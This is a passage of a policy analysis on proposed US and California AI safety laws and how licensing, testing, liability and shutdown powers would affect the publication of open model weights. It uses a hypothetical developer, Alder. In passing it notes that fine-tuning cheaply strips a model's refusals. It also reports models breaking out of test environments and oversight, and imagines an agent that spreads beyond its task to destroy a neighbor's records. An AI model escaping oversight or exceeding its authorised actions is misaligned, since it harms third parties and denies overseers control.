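SAFE and MONITOR could go further, because both make a model's release depend on conditions that apply to every covered developer. Those conditions could rule out publishing a model's weights even if neither bill mentions weights. For example, the regulator might require safeguards to withstand "reasonably foreseeable" attempts to remove them. A developer that hosts its model can meet that condition by watching for such attempts and closing accounts, but Alder's published model can't meet it because anyone can remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars.

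The choice of what to test has the same effect. Alder's model refuses to help and passes if evaluators test it as the company supplies it, but gives precise instructions and fails if they first fine-tune it, as an attacker would. Both are reasonable ways to test a hosted model, but only the second measures the danger of published weights. An agency could choose between them in a technical manual years after Congress had voted, so a member could support the bill without taking a position on open weights.

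License conditions that apply after release, such as a duty to trace serious misuse or withdraw the model on request, would also rule out publication.

Penalties can also deter publication when the law is unclear. The July version of FRONTIER set fines of up to $10 million per violation and counted each day as a separate violation. If Commerce suspended Alder's model for 45 days and strangers kept using their copies, Alder could in theory owe $450 million, one and a half times what the model cost to train. This assumes a court would treat a stranger's use as Alder's own, which is doubtful. But the first version of SB 1047 had a similar ambiguity in its shutdown duty, and open-weight developers did not want to wait for a court to resolve it.

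Congress could instead tell the regulator to compare a model only with what people can already download, or exempt open weights altogether, as the White House did in August. The software trade group that lobbied for open weights in early December had good reason to start before the committees settled on a text.

### Two complaints about the SAFE draft

Critics claim that the SAFE draft requires permission to publish and makes developers liable for modified copies of their models. The first claim is close to the truth for frontier developers, although strictly speaking MONITOR requires a license and SAFE does not. Under MONITOR, Alder could not publish its model until the regulator approved it. Under SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Secretary must act to block a release, so Alder could publish a model that met the standards without asking for approval. But Alder would still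 have to let government evaluators test the model first, and it could not lawfully release one that failed. The two bills would probably have the same result for Alder's model.

The claim about liability is weaker. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the July break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered. It fits ordinary misuse less well, because the model then does what its user intended, as it would if a stranger retrained Alder's model and ordered it to black out a region.

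A harder case is a modified agent that exceeds its instructions. Suppose a small business fine-tunes Alder's model to test its own network, and the agent spreads to a neighbor's network and destroys its records. Nobody intended this. The neighbor's lawyers would argue that it was still Alder's model, and Alder would argue that the business had changed it. SB 1047 addressed such cases by defining derivatives and setting a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. SAFE has no similar rule, so courts would have to decide how much modification turns Alder's model into someone else's. The critics have found a real uncertainty, but they overstate it when they say the draft makes developers liable for modified copies in general.

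### The opposite course: a safe harbor

The Manhattan Institute's proposed safe harbor would reduce liability instead. If Alder met the conditions before publishing, people harmed by someone else's version of the model could not sue Alder. The argument is that an open-weight developer cannot foresee or control what millions of users will do, and that its lawyers will tell it not to publish if it faces unlimited claims.

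The effect of a safe harbor depends mostly on its conditions. If Alder only has to publish its test results and warn users, it gets protection for a model it knows is dangerous. If it has to show that the model stays safe after fine-tuning, it gets no protection and will probably host the model instead. A safe harbor with strict conditions would push dangerous models toward structured access while encouraging developers to publish the others.

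The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of a broad safe harbor. Commenting on a blueprint for frontier AI rules, it argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, gives a developer's other obligations consequences. This seems right where the regulator is weak, because an understaffed agency will miss some dangerous models, and the fear of a lawsuit may be the only thing that makes a developer test them properly.

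Congress could combine the two approaches, because a safe harbor protects a developer from claims for damages without limiting the government's power to block a release. It could protect developers whose models pass a strict test and block models that fail it. This arrangement might attract open-weight companies that fear uncertainty more than regulation, but it would not help Alder.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

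California may act before Congress does. On 18 November Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, published recommendations for rules much stricter than those in SB 53. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists baseline safety standards for all developers, independent tests during training, development and deployment, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Under the recommendations, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

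The reference to all developers is consistent with Newsom's veto message and would bring in many more open-weight developers. The effect on them depends on the standards. A small model may meet them easily even after fine-tuning because it has few dangerous abilities to restore.

The shutdown power matters mainly for hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies named in the headline of LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), keep their best models on their own servers, where a kill switch works. The proposed tests before deployment are more relevant to open-weight models, provided that the state can forbid the release of a model that fails.

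Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, and Democrats control the legislature, so a California law is more plausible in 2027 than a federal one. Its survival would depend partly on Congress. SAFE, MONITOR and the revised version of FRONTIER would not override stronger state laws, but the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden them, and Anthropic's would override some.

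### A serious harm traced to open weights

If mandates failed because there had been no catastrophe, a serious harm that investigators can trace to a downloaded model could bring a mandate about. The attacks of autumn 2026 came closest, but they killed nobody, and investigators often could not tell which model the attackers had used.

A different kind of incident has been driving the legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to demand binding standards set by the government. They cited the summer's incidents with groups of AI agents, several whistleblowers and models that had escaped human oversight. Newsom's office likewise pointed to dozens of cases in which models had broken out of test environments. These are mostly failures by companies to control models on their own computers, which is why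 the bills focus so heavily on internal testing and use, and why any limit on publishing weights may come as a side effect.

The incidents have still made a mandate more likely, because supporters now have the bill texts they lacked in 2024. If a disaster occurred in the spring of 2027, a legislator could take the SAFE or MONITOR bill and add one sentence on model weights.

### A test and a threshold that people accept

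If proposals failed because the evidence was weak, a mandate would need a trusted way to tell which models are too dangerous to publish. Policymakers and developers have made progress on how much harm should count. The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft set nearly the same thresholds, about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and Politico noted that Anthropic's wording resembled California's laws.

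Even if everyone agrees on how much damage counts as a catastrophe, officials still need to know which test results predict one. Suppose Alder's model, once fine-tuned, completes a simulated attack on a power grid in three of ten attempts. Whether this means a serious risk of $1 billion in damage depends on how realistic the simulation was, how many attackers would try and how well the real grid's operators would respond. There is no accepted method for estimating that risk from the test result. The government's own test of hacking ability is classified, so outside experts cannot check whether it includes such a method.

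Capacity is a more practical obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a rule requiring tests before release can bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It also suggests that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The July bill proposed a new Under Secretary of Commerce to run the system but appropriated no money.

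A shortage of testers could hurt open-weight developers in particular. If a license requires a test and the queue is six months long, a company with a hosted model loses six months of sales. A company that gives its model away has less revenue to cover its expenses while it waits, and a Chinese competitor may publish an equivalent model in the meantime.

### Enforcement and China

Safeguards that survived fine-tuning would make a rule easier to enforce and would let a regulator allow some releases that it would now have to block. They would also make a mandate less necessary, but such safeguards are still unreliable.

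Hardware controls would build the check into the chips, which could, for example, block any large model that lacked an official signature. This would make stolen and foreign weights less useful. But chips already in use would lack this feature, and officials struggle to track where chips go. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that a customer called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

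Competition with China would be a weaker argument against a mandate if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, whether under an agreement between the two governments or for their own reasons. They had not done so by December 2026, though American limits on computing may delay their next releases. A delay would help supporters of a mandate less than an agreement would, because opponents could still say that the next Chinese model is coming.

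An agreement might also be easier to reach if American law already applied to everyone. The July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier developer as any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained such a model, which could include Moonshot. The Commerce Department would still have little power over a company with no American assets, but American negotiators could at least offer China equal treatment.

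### Divisions in the industry

If lobbying stopped earlier proposals, a split among the companies could allow one to pass. There are signs of a split. Anthropic refused to sign the July letter defending open weights. Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since called for standards that keep people in control of AI.

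However, companies that want regulation do not necessarily want a mandate. Anthropic's draft would make it hard to block any model, including an open one. Critics had expected the opposite. In July, Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt argued that the company claimed to oppose a ban on open weights while seeking to ban everything that makes them good. The draft does not fit that accusation well, though it still asks for tests, and Anthropic may have thought a modest bill had a better chance of passing.

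The open-weight side may have lost influence for unrelated reasons. Huang was its most prominent spokesman in July, and Hashim and colleagues expect more hearings and subpoenas for Nvidia in the new year. Members of Congress who suspect Nvidia of carelessness about China may be less receptive when it says that open weights help America compete. But Microsoft, Meta and more than 200 others signed the same letter.

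### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Bills from the present Congress expire when it ends, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to reintroduce them. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a weaker bill before January. The most obvious candidate was the Senate negotiators' draft. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week, but a month later Thune and Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal.

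A Democratic majority helps, since Democrats have sponsored most of the stricter proposals, but it will not be enough. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto whatever passes. Of the three House and Schiff proposals, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about returning to FRONTIER. Some other Republicans favor at least an emergency power. Nathaniel Moran helped introduce the July kill-switch bill, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

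President Trump's position is hard to predict. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write his administration's current practice into law, which might make it easier for him to accept. But a law would limit his discretion. The July version of FRONTIER made the Secretary's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A White House that prefers private agreements with companies may not want to give them up.

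The most likely federal law is one with an emergency power to block releases, because all five texts contain such a power and some Republicans already support it. Supporters of structured access would also need binding standards and a regulator willing to test models the way an attacker would use them.

Even a strict law might come late. If Congress passed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most of its rules would take effect on 1 January 2029. If open-weight models still trailed closed ones by six to seven months at hacking, anyone could by then download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of June 2028.
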